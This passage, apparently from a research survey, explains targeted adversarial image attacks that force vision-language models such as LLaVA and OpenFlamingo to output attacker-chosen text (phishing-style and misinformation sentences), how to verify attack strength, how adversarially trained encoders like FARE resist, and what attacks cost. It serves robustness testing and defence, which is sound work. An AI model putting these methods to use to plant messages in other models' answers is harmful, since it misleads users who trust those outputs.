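It is also not safe to assume that 500 iterations at 4/255 will be enough for other models. The vaccination sentence succeeded on all 25 photographs with LLaVA under those conditions, but on 83.8% with OpenFlamingo. For this string, Schlarmann and colleagues chose stock photographs of patients and syringes for LLaVA, while the OpenFlamingo test used ordinary COCO pictures, so either the model or the photographs could account for the difference.

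### Why exact strings take so long

Part of the reason follows from how greedy decoding works. It produces the target only if each target token is the most probable one given the tokens before it. The next table gives invented probabilities for "Please reset your password" at four points in an attack, treating each word as one token. Each probability assumes the earlier target words are already in place.

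| | Original picture | Early | Later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| "reset" | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| "your" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "password" | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Loss | 17.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose that in the "early" column the word "A" still has a probability of 0.60 as the opening word. The model then writes "A herd of horses", and the high probabilities further down the column have no effect on the output. In the "later" column, "Please" is the most likely opening word, but suppose "check" has a probability of 0.48 as the second word, just ahead of "reset". The model then writes "Please check", so the exact-output attack still fails even though the loss has fallen by more than 90% from its starting value. An untargeted attack would already have succeeded, because "Please check" doesn't describe horses.

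A search like this can steadily reduce the loss for many iterations before the success rate rises. This would explain the flat start of the OpenFlamingo curve, but Schlarmann and Hein's table gives only success rates, not the losses needed to confirm this.

The picture has little to do with producing the last two words in the example, because a language model is already likely to produce "password" after "Please reset your". The random characters of a shortened web address are much harder to predict, so the picture has to determine almost every token. That may be why the web addresses and the email command did poorly on LLaVA. This is a guess, and the vaccination sentence fits it badly, because it is ordinary English and still failed on 12 of 25 photographs.

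#### One picture has to serve every token

All the target tokens depend on the same pixels. If raising one colour value by one level would increase the log-probability of "Please" by 0.003 and decrease that of "reset" by 0.002, the net change is positive. The attack therefore raises the value, even though "reset" becomes slightly less likely. It makes this kind of compromise for every colour value at every iteration.

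The balance also shifts during the run. For a token with probability p, the loss pulls on that token's logit with a strength of 1 − p. In the "early" column, the pull is 0.80 for "Please" and only 0.05 for "password". The attack therefore works mainly on the tokens that are furthest behind, and meanwhile a token that was ahead can slip back. The formula is exact, but any claim about how often tokens conflict in a large model, or how much time this adds, is an inference.

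#### The gradient turns within a tiny box

There is better evidence that the gradient changes direction as the picture changes. On OpenFlamingo, success rose from 0% at 10 iterations to 83% at 5,000, even though the box of allowed pictures was only three levels wide. If the loss had a constant slope throughout that box, the gradient would have the same signs at every point. A few steps of size ε would then move every colour value to its best limit, and further iterations would add nothing. The gradient must therefore change sign for many colour values even within one level of the original. The table doesn't show how quickly this happens or how much of the delay it causes.

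In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that plain PGD could not force LLaVA to produce exact outputs. They attribute this to the target probability being a long chain of conditional probabilities, to the approximation error added at each step of the search, and to PGD's tendency to get stuck in local optima. They also argue that clipping the image back into the allowed range makes the gradient discontinuous.

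Their own attack replaces the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It also replaces clipping with a smooth function whose output always stays inside the box. On four open models and five prompts, it produced the wanted text in 78% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence for the new attack, but the comparison with PGD changes both things at once, so we can't tell which change PGD needed. Clipping is unlikely to rule out success, since APGD also clips and reached 100% on LLaVA in the *Robust CLIP* experiment.

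#### How much room the attacker has

A larger perturbation budget cannot hurt a perfect search, because every picture allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. It also makes each solution easier to reach, because if the slope of the loss is constant, a budget four times as large lets the loss fall four times as far. The success rates measured at 500 iterations are consistent with this on both models. The larger budget plausibly speeds up the search because it allows more solutions, but nobody has counted them.

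Schlarmann and Hein came close to a direct test when they let the attacker alter more pixels while keeping ε at 1/255 and the number of iterations at 500. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which can receive example pictures with captions before the picture in question. With four examples in the prompt, altering only the last picture produced the password sentence in 53.2% of cases, and altering all five pictures produced it in 86%. For the vaccination sentence, success rose from 4.3% to 23.2%.

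Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured a similar effect inside language models. He altered activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token of its input, and counted how many output tokens he could dictate exactly. The maximum followed a simple rule:

t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the share of each vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of contexts in which the same change has to work. The constant κ depends on the model. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker had to control about 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output.

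This supports the idea that every target token uses up some of the attacker's freedom, but only by analogy, and the analogy soon breaks down. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the choice among all the pictures allowed at 1/255 amounts to about 239,000 bits. If pixels worked like activations, and each output token took about 16 bits to specify, this would be enough to determine about 600 tokens. The attack on OpenFlamingo struggled with eight words, so counting the possible pictures clearly overstates what a search can achieve.

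Attacks that alter more pixels can succeed less often. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) ran a text-targeted PGD attack on videos shown to Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, at 2/255 and with at most 500 steps. They counted a success only if the model named the target object, confirmed its presence and denied that the original object was there. The attack succeeded 17.2% of the time when the model saw 4 frames, all of them altered, and 6.3% of the time when it saw 20. They suggest that each extra frame also carries more evidence of the original scene that the attack has to override. 500 steps may also have been too few for a problem five times as large.

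The n in Fort's rule may matter for images too. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) tried to train a single image that would make a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model reply to any instruction with a fixed sentence. Each image was trained for up to 12 hours and tested on 1,000 held-out instructions. Success was 0% at perturbation limits of 1/255 and 2/255, and 94% at 4/255. With one fixed prompt, the *Robust CLIP* attack had reached 100% at 2/255. The two experiments used different versions of LLaVA and different optimisers, so the gap is only a hint that an attack needs a larger perturbation to work on many prompts.

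### Which attacks need thousands of iterations

Thousands of iterations are easiest to justify when the perturbation budget is small and the target is an exact string. In *Robust CLIP*, 500 iterations were enough for exact strings once the budget was raised from 2/255 to 4/255. Looser targets can need even fewer.

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) tests different iteration counts on Florence-2, an open model that handles several visual tasks. One altered picture had to mislead the model on several tasks at once. Attacks at 16/255 with 100 iterations gave the best balance between success and computing time. At very high counts, success levelled off and may have declined, which the paper attributes to overfitting to particular tasks.

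The useful number of iterations varies widely among content-targeted attacks that have to transfer to other models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), going from 300 to 500 iterations raised the success rate only from 60.0% to 62.3%, whereas in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) the largest gains came over the first 10,000 iterations.

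Most tests on the newer open models use one fixed number of iterations, so failed attacks are hard to interpret. Zini and colleagues used 50 iterations even when they raised the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.20. The success rate of content-targeted attacks then rose to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL but stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be harder to steer, or 50 iterations may be too few to find a solution within the larger budget. They also tried an attack through the whole of Qwen2.5-VL, which ran for more than 20 minutes without success. That result is weak evidence of robustness because they reported no iteration count or comparison with longer runs.

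A large budget and a short target do not always make an attack quick. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) used the three-token target "A coconut." and a budget of 16/255 against Qwen2.5-VL. The attack had two stages of 500 iterations each, the first through the vision encoder alone and the second through the whole model. Only 38 of 200 photographs counted as susceptible. Another 153 counted as resistant because the loss in the first stage stayed too high, and for the other nine the loss was low but the model never mentioned a coconut. The step size was fixed at 4/255, a quarter of the budget, and a poor choice of step size could partly explain why so few photographs were susceptible.

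The text-targeted attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on still photographs probably needed a better objective rather than more iterations. Its target was a short label such as "dog", and its strict success rate stayed near 24% at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They optimised each picture for one question about its main object, but also tested it on other questions. They stopped the attack as soon as every token of the label ranked first, because further optimisation degraded the model's language.

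Zhang and colleagues' own method makes the encoding of a picture resemble that of another photograph, patch by patch, and does not depend on any question. With 500 steps it reached 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. However, it had not converged on LLaVA-1.5 after 500 steps, and they left that model out of their results. So for a content-targeted attack, too, a number of steps that works well on one model can be too few on another.

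Some attacks mostly fail even after a very long search. Bailey and colleagues also trained images to make LLaVA answer every question as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. After up to 30,000 steps, the success rate was 0% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, 10% with a limit of 16/255, and 85% with no limit.

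## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, because anyone can give it the altered image and see the result. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one number of iterations, found no working image within the allowed changes. A results table looks the same whether the model resisted or the search was poor, but a tester can often find signs of a poor search in numbers that the attack already computes.

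### Signs of a failed search

If the success rate is still rising at the last iteration, as it was for OpenFlamingo, the search stopped too early. A flat curve within a single APGD run does not prove that the search was long enough, because APGD's shrinking steps slow progress towards the end even if better adversarial images exist. Comparing complete runs of different lengths, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, avoids this problem.

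When the loss stops improving, it may have reached its best value, or the search may be stuck. Croce and Hein could tell that PGD was stuck on four defended classifiers because APGD reached a higher loss in the same box. A tester who doesn't have a better search can restart from random points, or change the step size or the loss. If all these runs end at about the same value, that value is more likely to be the best one.

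A sign step doesn't change a colour value whose gradient is zero, so if the whole gradient is zero, the attack returns its starting picture even after 10,000 iterations. This can happen when a defence rounds pixel values before the encoder, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Counting the zeros in the gradient after one backward pass is enough to check for this.

A larger ε gives the attack more room to search, so a success rate that stays low and flat as ε grows may mean the search was too weak. The text-targeted attack by Zhang and colleagues and the content-targeted attack by Zini and colleagues on Phi-3.5-Vision both showed this pattern.

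Running an untargeted attack on a classifier at ε = 0.5 can show whether the attack is too weak. At that budget, the attack can turn every picture into the same uniform grey picture, and the classifier can give that picture only one label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and any higher measurement proves that the attack failed. There is no equivalent test for attacks that target an exact string, since there may be no picture that makes the model write it.

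### Dividing the logits

Tiny gradients can make a classifier look much more robust than it is, as happened with a CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested. It labeled 81.30% of clean pictures correctly, and its accuracy was still 79.67% after 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 (almost 8/255). A combination of other attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

The loss was to blame. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

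∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum covers every label except the true one, y. If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. With exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But a computer working in single precision, a common number format, stores anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero, and zero has no sign to follow.

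In the earlier example, "horse" had a logit of 6 and "cow" a logit of 4, which gives "cow" a probability of about 0.12. If the network multiplied all its logits by 60, the gap would grow from 2 to 120 and the probability of "cow" would fall to about 10⁻⁵². The computer would store that as zero, so PGD would have no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein divided the classifier's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes neither its decisions nor its adversarial examples. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 iterations of PGD achieved very little. After the division, fewer entries were zero, and 100 iterations measured the classifier's weakness much more accurately.

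The number of iterations alone therefore can't measure an attack's strength. The attacks before and after the division had the same iteration count, the same ε and the same decisions to overturn, but only the one after the division worked. Running the failed attack for longer would have helped little, because repeating a step of zero doesn't change the input. Changing the loss also solves the problem. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in which the scale of the logits cancels, reached 41.16% without any division. The classifier's developers had reported 43.17%, so they had not made this mistake, but a later tester using a standard attack easily could.

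An exact-output attack mostly avoids this problem. It raises the log-probability of a chosen token t, whose gradient is ∇z_t − Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, where the sum is now over all tokens. When the model is certain of another token y, this becomes ∇z_t − ∇z_y, which doesn't shrink as the model grows more confident. If an exact-output attack on a vision-language model has zero gradients, the cause is probably something else, such as the preprocessing or the number format.

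### AutoAttack and its audit of 49 classifiers

Any single attack can fail on some model, so Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which leaves the tester nothing to tune. A picture counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. The third, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that gives the picture a different label, instead of searching inside a box of fixed size. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

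"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from recent papers on defences and compared the results with the robust accuracy each paper had reported. The table also shows how each of AutoAttack's four attacks did by itself. The last column gives each attack's worst result, which is the largest gap in robust accuracy between it and the best of the four on the same classifier.

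| Attack | Setting | Classifiers on which it beat the published figure | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 target labels, 100 iterations each | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target labels, 100 iterations each | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

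Together, AutoAttack's four attacks found a lower robust accuracy than the published one for 48 of the 49 classifiers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from a published 64.25% to zero. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. That variant used 36,000 iterations per picture, while AutoAttack used at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

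The audit also shows that a white-box attack has failed when a black-box attack does better, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. One defence made the classifier's output jump abruptly as the picture changed, so the gradient was of little use in choosing how to change the picture. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered this to 32.34%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowered it to 20.44%.

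AutoAttack was too weak for this classifier as well. It reduced accuracy to 18.50%, but a longer run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Classifiers with a random component need an adapted version, in which APGD averages 20 gradients before each step. On all nine such classifiers tested, this version reduced accuracy below the published figure, and on seven the difference was more than 10 points.

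AutoAttack can't be applied directly to models that generate text, because two of its parts, targeted DLR and targeted FAB, need a fixed list of labels. Tests of defended vision-language models rely mostly on APGD with cross-entropy, which had the worst single failure of the four attacks in the audit. That failure occurred in an untargeted attack. Attacks that aim for an exact output use a different gradient, so they may not fail in the same way.

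### Vision encoders trained to resist

Most of these defences use adversarial training on the vision encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP in this way and put the new encoder into LLaVA without changing anything else. They compared two methods. TeCoA, an older method, uses labelled photographs and teaches the encoder to match an attacked photograph with the name of its class. FARE, their own method, needs no labels. For each photograph x it searches for the attacked version z that maximises

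‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

and then adjusts the encoder to make that maximum smaller. Here φ is the new encoder and φ₀ is the original CLIP. The attacked picture should give nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gave for the clean one, so the language model can go on working with vectors it knows. The retraining took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

They then repeated the exact-output attack, which had succeeded against undefended LLaVA on all 150 combinations of string and photograph with 10,000 iterations. When the TeCoA and FARE encoders were trained at ε = 4/255, no attack succeeded at a strength of 2/255 or 4/255. When they were trained at 2/255, no attack succeeded at 2/255, but at 4/255 five succeeded against TeCoA (3.3%) and three against FARE (2.0%), a difference too small to rank the two methods.

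#### Later tests with larger budgets

Two studies from 2025 repeated the test with larger budgets and added new models. *Robust-LLaVA* retrained LLaVA to work with a billion-parameter vision encoder that had been adversarially trained at 4/255. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained a new CLIP from scratch on attacked pictures from the web, then trained LLaVA on attacked pictures too. For their most robust model, the attacks in the LLaVA training were at 8/255.

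The table gives exact-output success rates. All the TeCoA and FARE encoders in it were trained at 4/255. A dash means the study reports no test at that entry's budget.

| Study | Iterations | Attempts per figure | Encoder or model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 10,000 | 150 | TeCoA | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 10,000 | 150 | FARE | 0% | 0% | – | – |
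| *Robust-LLaVA* | 10,000 | 75 | FARE | 0% | 0% | 12% | – |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | 10,000 | 75 | New encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 | 60 | TeCoA | – | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 | 60 | FARE | – | 0% | 1.7% | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 | 60 | Most robust new model | – | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

FARE's resistance at 4/255 is the best supported result here. Three studies with different photographs found no successes, and the attack passes the check with a larger ε, because the same 5,000 iterations that failed at 4/255 succeeded 65% of the time at 16/255. This doesn't prove that FARE always resists at 4/255, since zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and a better search might find pictures that APGD missed.

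The studies disagree about FARE at 8/255. The table gives success rates of 1.7% and 12%, but in June 2026 Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks were again "largely successful" at this budget. They describe FARE's resistance at smaller budgets as only partial. Like *Robust-LLaVA*, they used 10,000 iterations, three target captions and 25 COCO photographs, so attack length can't explain the gap between those two studies. Their FARE wasn't weaker in general either, since its captions of COCO photographs scored 17.91 under a strong untargeted attack at 8/255, against 18.03 in *Robust-LLaVA*.

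One difference is that Malik and colleagues had retrained FARE for images of 336 by 336 pixels, while the original works at 224 by 224. The larger size gives the attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change, which may make it easier to produce an exact string, but none of the studies tested this. Until someone does, a result for FARE at 8/255 applies only to the version tested. FARE's failure at 8/255 doesn't contradict the zeros at 4/255, because its training didn't include changes as large as 8/255.

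#### How far to trust the newer models

At 8/255, newly trained encoders did better than FARE in two of the three studies that tested them, *Robust-LLaVA* and the 2026 study. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues used an encoder with the same architecture as the original CLIP, trained on attacked pictures and their captions from the web. It suppressed the targeted attacks at 8/255 that broke FARE. They argue that FARE's design limits it, because it has to keep its vectors close to the original CLIP's.

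Wang and colleagues found that their new encoder alone was not enough to protect LLaVA at 16/255. With the new encoder and otherwise ordinary training, the attack succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at 8/255, the same as with FARE, but in 55% at 16/255, about twice the rate with TeCoA. Training LLaVA on attacked pictures as well cut the rate at 16/255 to 20% or 3.3%, depending on the strength of the attacks used in training.

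The attack hardly ever succeeded against the best of these models, even at 16/255, so it is hard to tell how robust that model is. A low success rate at every budget could mean that the model strongly resists attack or that the search doesn't work on it.

Two other observations suggest that the gradients did carry information. The captions under attack got much worse as ε grew, with the average CIDEr score falling from 107.8 at 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues could also make out parts of the target sentence in the attacked pictures, and meaningless gradients could hardly have produced those letters. The obvious next test would be a longer run at 16/255.

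#### An attack that is strong enough for one model may be too weak for another

The exact-output attack succeeded every time against undefended LLaVA, but that doesn't show it was strong enough to test the defended versions. Schlarmann and colleagues ran into this problem in their untargeted tests on OpenFlamingo. They compared the older attack by Schlarmann and Hein with their new one, at 4/255 on 200 COCO photographs. A lower CIDEr score means a stronger attack.

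| Encoder | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |

Both attacks ruined the captions on the undefended model, so those results gave little reason to prefer either one. On the defended model, the caption score after the older attack was more than twice the score after the newer one. The newer attack also took only 40 minutes, while the older one took more than five hours.

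The attack is strong because it tries more starting points and concentrates computation on the photographs where it has not yet succeeded. COCO has five human captions for each photograph, and the attack runs 100 iterations of APGD against each caption in half precision, a faster number format that rounds more coarsely. It drops a photograph as soon as its score falls below 10. For the remaining photographs, it continues from the best attack so far in single precision, which is slower but makes the attack stronger.

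Malik and colleagues saw the same effect on LLaVA with FARE at 8/255. The score was 48.55 after one run of 100 iterations against a single caption, and 17.91 after the combined attack. None of these studies reports a similar comparison of attack methods for exact-output attacks on defended encoders, so the zeros in the large table all depend on APGD.

### What a zero success rate leaves out

A model that described every photograph as "a dog" would have an exact-output success rate of 0%, because it would never output the attacker's sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore report caption quality alongside the success rate. At 4/255, where the attack did not make any defended model output the target strings, the average CIDEr score under attack was 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 107.8 with their most robust model. They suspect that TeCoA resists the attack partly because it relies less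 on the image.

A failed attack can still affect the model's answer. In one of their examples, the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing" and the photograph showed a parked motorcycle. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE answered that "a Sellwood sign is on the side of the road". Under the definition, this is a failed attack, but the model no longer describes the photograph correctly.

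Untargeted attacks, which aim only to cause errors, do far more damage than targeted ones. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE scored 102.4 on clean COCO photographs and 40.9 under an untargeted attack at 4/255, the same budget at which no targeted attack produced the attacker's string. The FARE encoder's classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.4% to 33.3%. Newer encoders lose less but are still vulnerable. The one that Malik and colleagues preferred fell from 120.31 to 53.14 at 8/255. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these encoders block planted sentences at small budgets, but not that their answers can be trusted under attack.

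A model described as "adversarially trained" may not be robust either. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its average caption score on clean images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8 and its robustness didn't improve. Wang and colleagues tried the same thing, and the resulting model didn't work at all. In both studies, the method helped only when the encoder was already robust.

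A robust encoder can also stop protecting a model if it is paired with a weaker one, because the attacker only has to fool the weaker encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* combined its new encoder with the ordinary CLIP, which improved the captions of clean photographs. But under 100 iterations of APGD at 4/255, the combination's COCO score fell to 18.07, compared with 93.21 for the robust encoder alone.

### A checklist for robustness claims

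A claim that a model resists a targeted attack deserves more trust if the answer to these questions is yes:

- Did the tester run the complete attack at two or more lengths, and did the longest run find nothing new?
- Does the same attack succeed against the same model when ε is larger?
- Did the tester check for zero gradients, and try a second loss or a second kind of attack?
- If there was a black-box test, did it do no better than the white-box one?
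- Are there several target strings and enough attempts? After 60 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 5%.
- Does the report give the quality of the model's answers, both on clean pictures and under attack?
- If the defence changes images at random, did the attack take that into account?
- Does the claim keep to the goal, the values of ε and the exact model version in the test, including its resolution and any second encoder?

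## Working out what an attack costs

Longer runs, more target strings and larger budgets make a robustness test more convincing, but each multiplies the computing cost. On a 7-billion-parameter model, one attack of 10,000 iterations takes roughly half an hour on a data-centre GPU. Attacking hundreds of pictures therefore takes a tester weeks, but an attacker who needs only one picture pays a few dollars.

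### Counting the passes

The number of passes it takes to attack one picture is

iterations × passes per iteration × restarts × targets × models attacked at once

where a pass is one trip forward through the model and one trip back. Multiplying this by the price of a pass gives the cost of one picture, and multiplying again by the number of pictures gives the cost of a test.

PGD and APGD need one pass per iteration, but some attacks need many more. Against classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before every step, so 100 iterations took as much computation as 2,000 with one gradient each. An attack on program files can't change a byte by a tiny fraction, so it tries many replacements at each step and keeps the best. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), trying more replacements per step strengthens such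 an attack only up to a point. An attack that has to fool several models with one picture needs a pass through each model at every iteration. If the models differ in size, adding up the computation for each is more accurate than multiplying one model's computation by the number of models.

An iteration count alone doesn't show how many forward and backward passes an attack uses. *AttackBench* criticises papers on new attacks for comparing attacks that were allowed different numbers of these passes, which can unfairly favour one attack.

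AutoAttack's default settings show how the factors combine. Each of its four attacks uses one restart and targets one model. APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 iterations, and the targeted versions of APGD and FAB take 100 × 9 = 900 each, so these three take at most 1,900 iterations per picture. Square Attack makes at most 5,000 more queries, which are forward passes only.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass if the attack computes gradients for the picture and not for the weights. Square Attack's 5,000 queries therefore take about as much compute as 2,500 iterations, which is more than half of the maximum total.

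Few pictures need the maximum, because a tester who wants only the combined result can drop a picture as soon as one attack breaks it. One CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's audit labelled 87.14% of pictures correctly before any attack and 44.75% after the first. Dropping the broken pictures would cut the average for this classifier to at most about 890 iterations and 2,200 queries per picture, less than half of the maximum. The average would be higher for a classifier that resists more attacks.

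The name "AutoAttack" doesn't settle the count either. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, describe the default as five restarts of each gradient attack, which comes to 1,500 iterations instead of 1,900. They also ran a much larger multi-target attack, with 100 iterations, 20 restarts and nine target labels:

100 × 20 × 9 = 18,000 iterations per picture

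The extra compute made the attacks only slightly more effective. The classifier can decline to answer when it is unsure, with a threshold set so that it rejects at most 5% of the pictures it would have labelled correctly. On the pictures it did answer, its accuracy was 58.21% under PGD with 1,000 iterations in total, 57.57% under PGD with 10,000, and 56.18% under the multi-target attack with 18,000. These attacks only had to cause an error. Longer runs help far more when an attack must produce an exact string at a small budget.

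### One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model

The price of a pass depends on the size of the model and the length of its input. A rough estimate for an exact-output attack needs four assumptions:

- The model has 7 billion parameters and uses each of them once per token.
- The input is 600 tokens long. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, supplies 576 of them, and the question and target sentence supply the rest.
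- Each parameter needs four operations per token: a multiplication and an addition on the way forward, and about the same on the way back. Training would need two more to compute gradients for the weights, but the attack leaves the weights alone.
- The GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second in half precision.

One iteration then takes 7 × 10⁹ × 600 × 4 = 1.68 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.168 seconds. An attack of 10,000 iterations takes 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes.

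The estimate leaves out the vision encoder, which adds about 4% if it has 300 million parameters, and the comparisons between tokens, which add little at this length. The assumptions matter more. A 224-by-224-pixel image supplies only 256 tokens, which roughly halves the time, while single precision could make it several times longer.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran their exact-output test on every combination of six target strings, 25 photographs, five encoders and two perturbation budgets, for a total of 1,500 attacks and 15 million iterations. At 28 minutes each, the attacks would take 700 hours (29 days) on one GPU, or under four days on eight.

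Most of that time goes into failed attacks. The attack failed in 1,192 of the 1,500 cases, all of them with defended encoders. The failures alone would have taken about 556 hours, because a tester can stop a run early only after it succeeds.

Testing a defence can take more GPU time than building it. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained a CLIP encoder with two passes through the ImageNet photographs, using ten PGD steps for each. At the same GPU speed, retraining an encoder with 300 million parameters this way would take about a day. The 300 exact-output attacks on that encoder would take about three days with the smaller picture size and six with the larger.

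### Checking the estimate against a measured runtime

Schlarmann and colleagues report that the older attack by Schlarmann and Hein took 5 hours and 8 minutes to attack OpenFlamingo on 200 pictures. If it ran for 500 iterations per picture, as it did in the original study, each iteration took about 0.18 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would take about 31 minutes.

The estimate seems to match the measured 28 minutes so closely because several differences roughly cancelled out. OpenFlamingo has 9 billion parameters, but the picture enters its language model through extra attention layers instead of taking up hundreds of token positions, so the formula would predict a much shorter time than 0.18 seconds. However, the measured attack ran in single precision on an unspecified GPU, and the total may include time spent generating and scoring captions. The comparison supports half an hour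 as an order of magnitude, but the true figure for another model could easily be ten minutes or two hours. Anyone planning a test can get a better figure by timing 100 iterations on their own machine.

GPU prices differ between providers and change often, so the next table uses two assumed rates, $2 and $8 an hour, to give a range.

| Job | GPU time | At $2 an hour | At $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
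| One attack, 500 iterations | 84 seconds | $0.05 | $0.19 |
| One attack, 10,000 iterations | 28 minutes | $0.93 | $3.73 |
| 1,500 attacks, 500 iterations each | 35 hours | $70 | $280 |
| 1,500 attacks, 10,000 iterations each | 700 hours | $1,400 | $5,600 |

A company about to release a model can afford the full test. It is a serious expense for a university group, especially as the group will probably have to repeat the test each time it changes the defence.

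### Why cost limits testers more than attackers

Schlarmann and Hein used 500 iterations per attack in their main tables because more would have taken too much compute. Their table of untargeted attacks covers four datasets, two perturbation budgets and three ways of prompting the model, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. That comes to 24,000 attacks and 12 million iterations, or nearly 26 days on one GPU at about 0.18 seconds per iteration. With 10,000 iterations per attack, the same table would have taken about 17 months.

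In the follow-up study, Schlarmann and colleagues also put their encoders into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, but they measured only its performance on clean images because a robustness test would again have needed too much compute. The missing robustness figures for the larger model are therefore not evidence that it resists attack.

A tester measuring a success rate has to attack many pictures, including difficult ones. An attacker can choose an easy picture, try another if it fails, and stop at the first success. If the attack works on a share p of photographs, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. The vaccination sentence succeeded on only 4% of photographs against OpenFlamingo at 1/255 with 500 iterations, so an attacker who doesn't care which photograph carries the message would need about 25 attempts, or 12,500 iterations. At the measured speed, that takes less than 40 minutes.

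Zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a 2% success rate would need about 50 attempts of 10,000 iterations each, which would take roughly a day on one GPU and cost less than $200 even at the higher GPU price. A tester would have to spend considerably more than that to rule out such an attack. The true rate may also be zero, in which case more attempts would not help the attacker.

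The attacker can also spread the cost over many victims. If 100,000 people ask a model about the same altered picture, a $4 attack costs less than a hundredth of a cent per person. These figures apply to a model whose weights the attacker can download. If the weights are hidden, the attacker has to pay for queries or hope that a picture made using another model transfers.

### How attacks have become cheaper

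The simplest way to save computing time is to try a fast attack first and use a slower one only on the pictures where it fails. The untargeted attack by Schlarmann and colleagues does this with up to five short runs in half precision, followed by one in single precision. It took an average of 40 minutes for 200 pictures, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes for the older attack, and was stronger in all eight comparisons.

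If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of three stages, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of pictures that survive the first and second stages, the average cost per picture is

c₁ + s₁c₂ + s₁s₂c₃

Suppose a staged attack makes five 100-iteration runs in half precision, each of which breaks half of the remaining pictures, and then a final 100-iteration run in single precision on the pictures that are left. If a half-precision iteration takes half as much compute as a single-precision one, the five runs take the equivalent of about 97 single-precision iterations per picture, and the final run adds about three. A single attack of 500 single-precision iterations on every picture would take five times as much compute. If no picture breaks, the staged attack takes the equivalent of 350 iterations per picture, 30% less than the single attack.

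The stages also have different goals. Each short run on a caption works against a different human description. For questions about pictures, Schlarmann and colleagues use the five most common human answers, then try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". One description or answer can be a much better starting point than another, which a single long run would not reveal.

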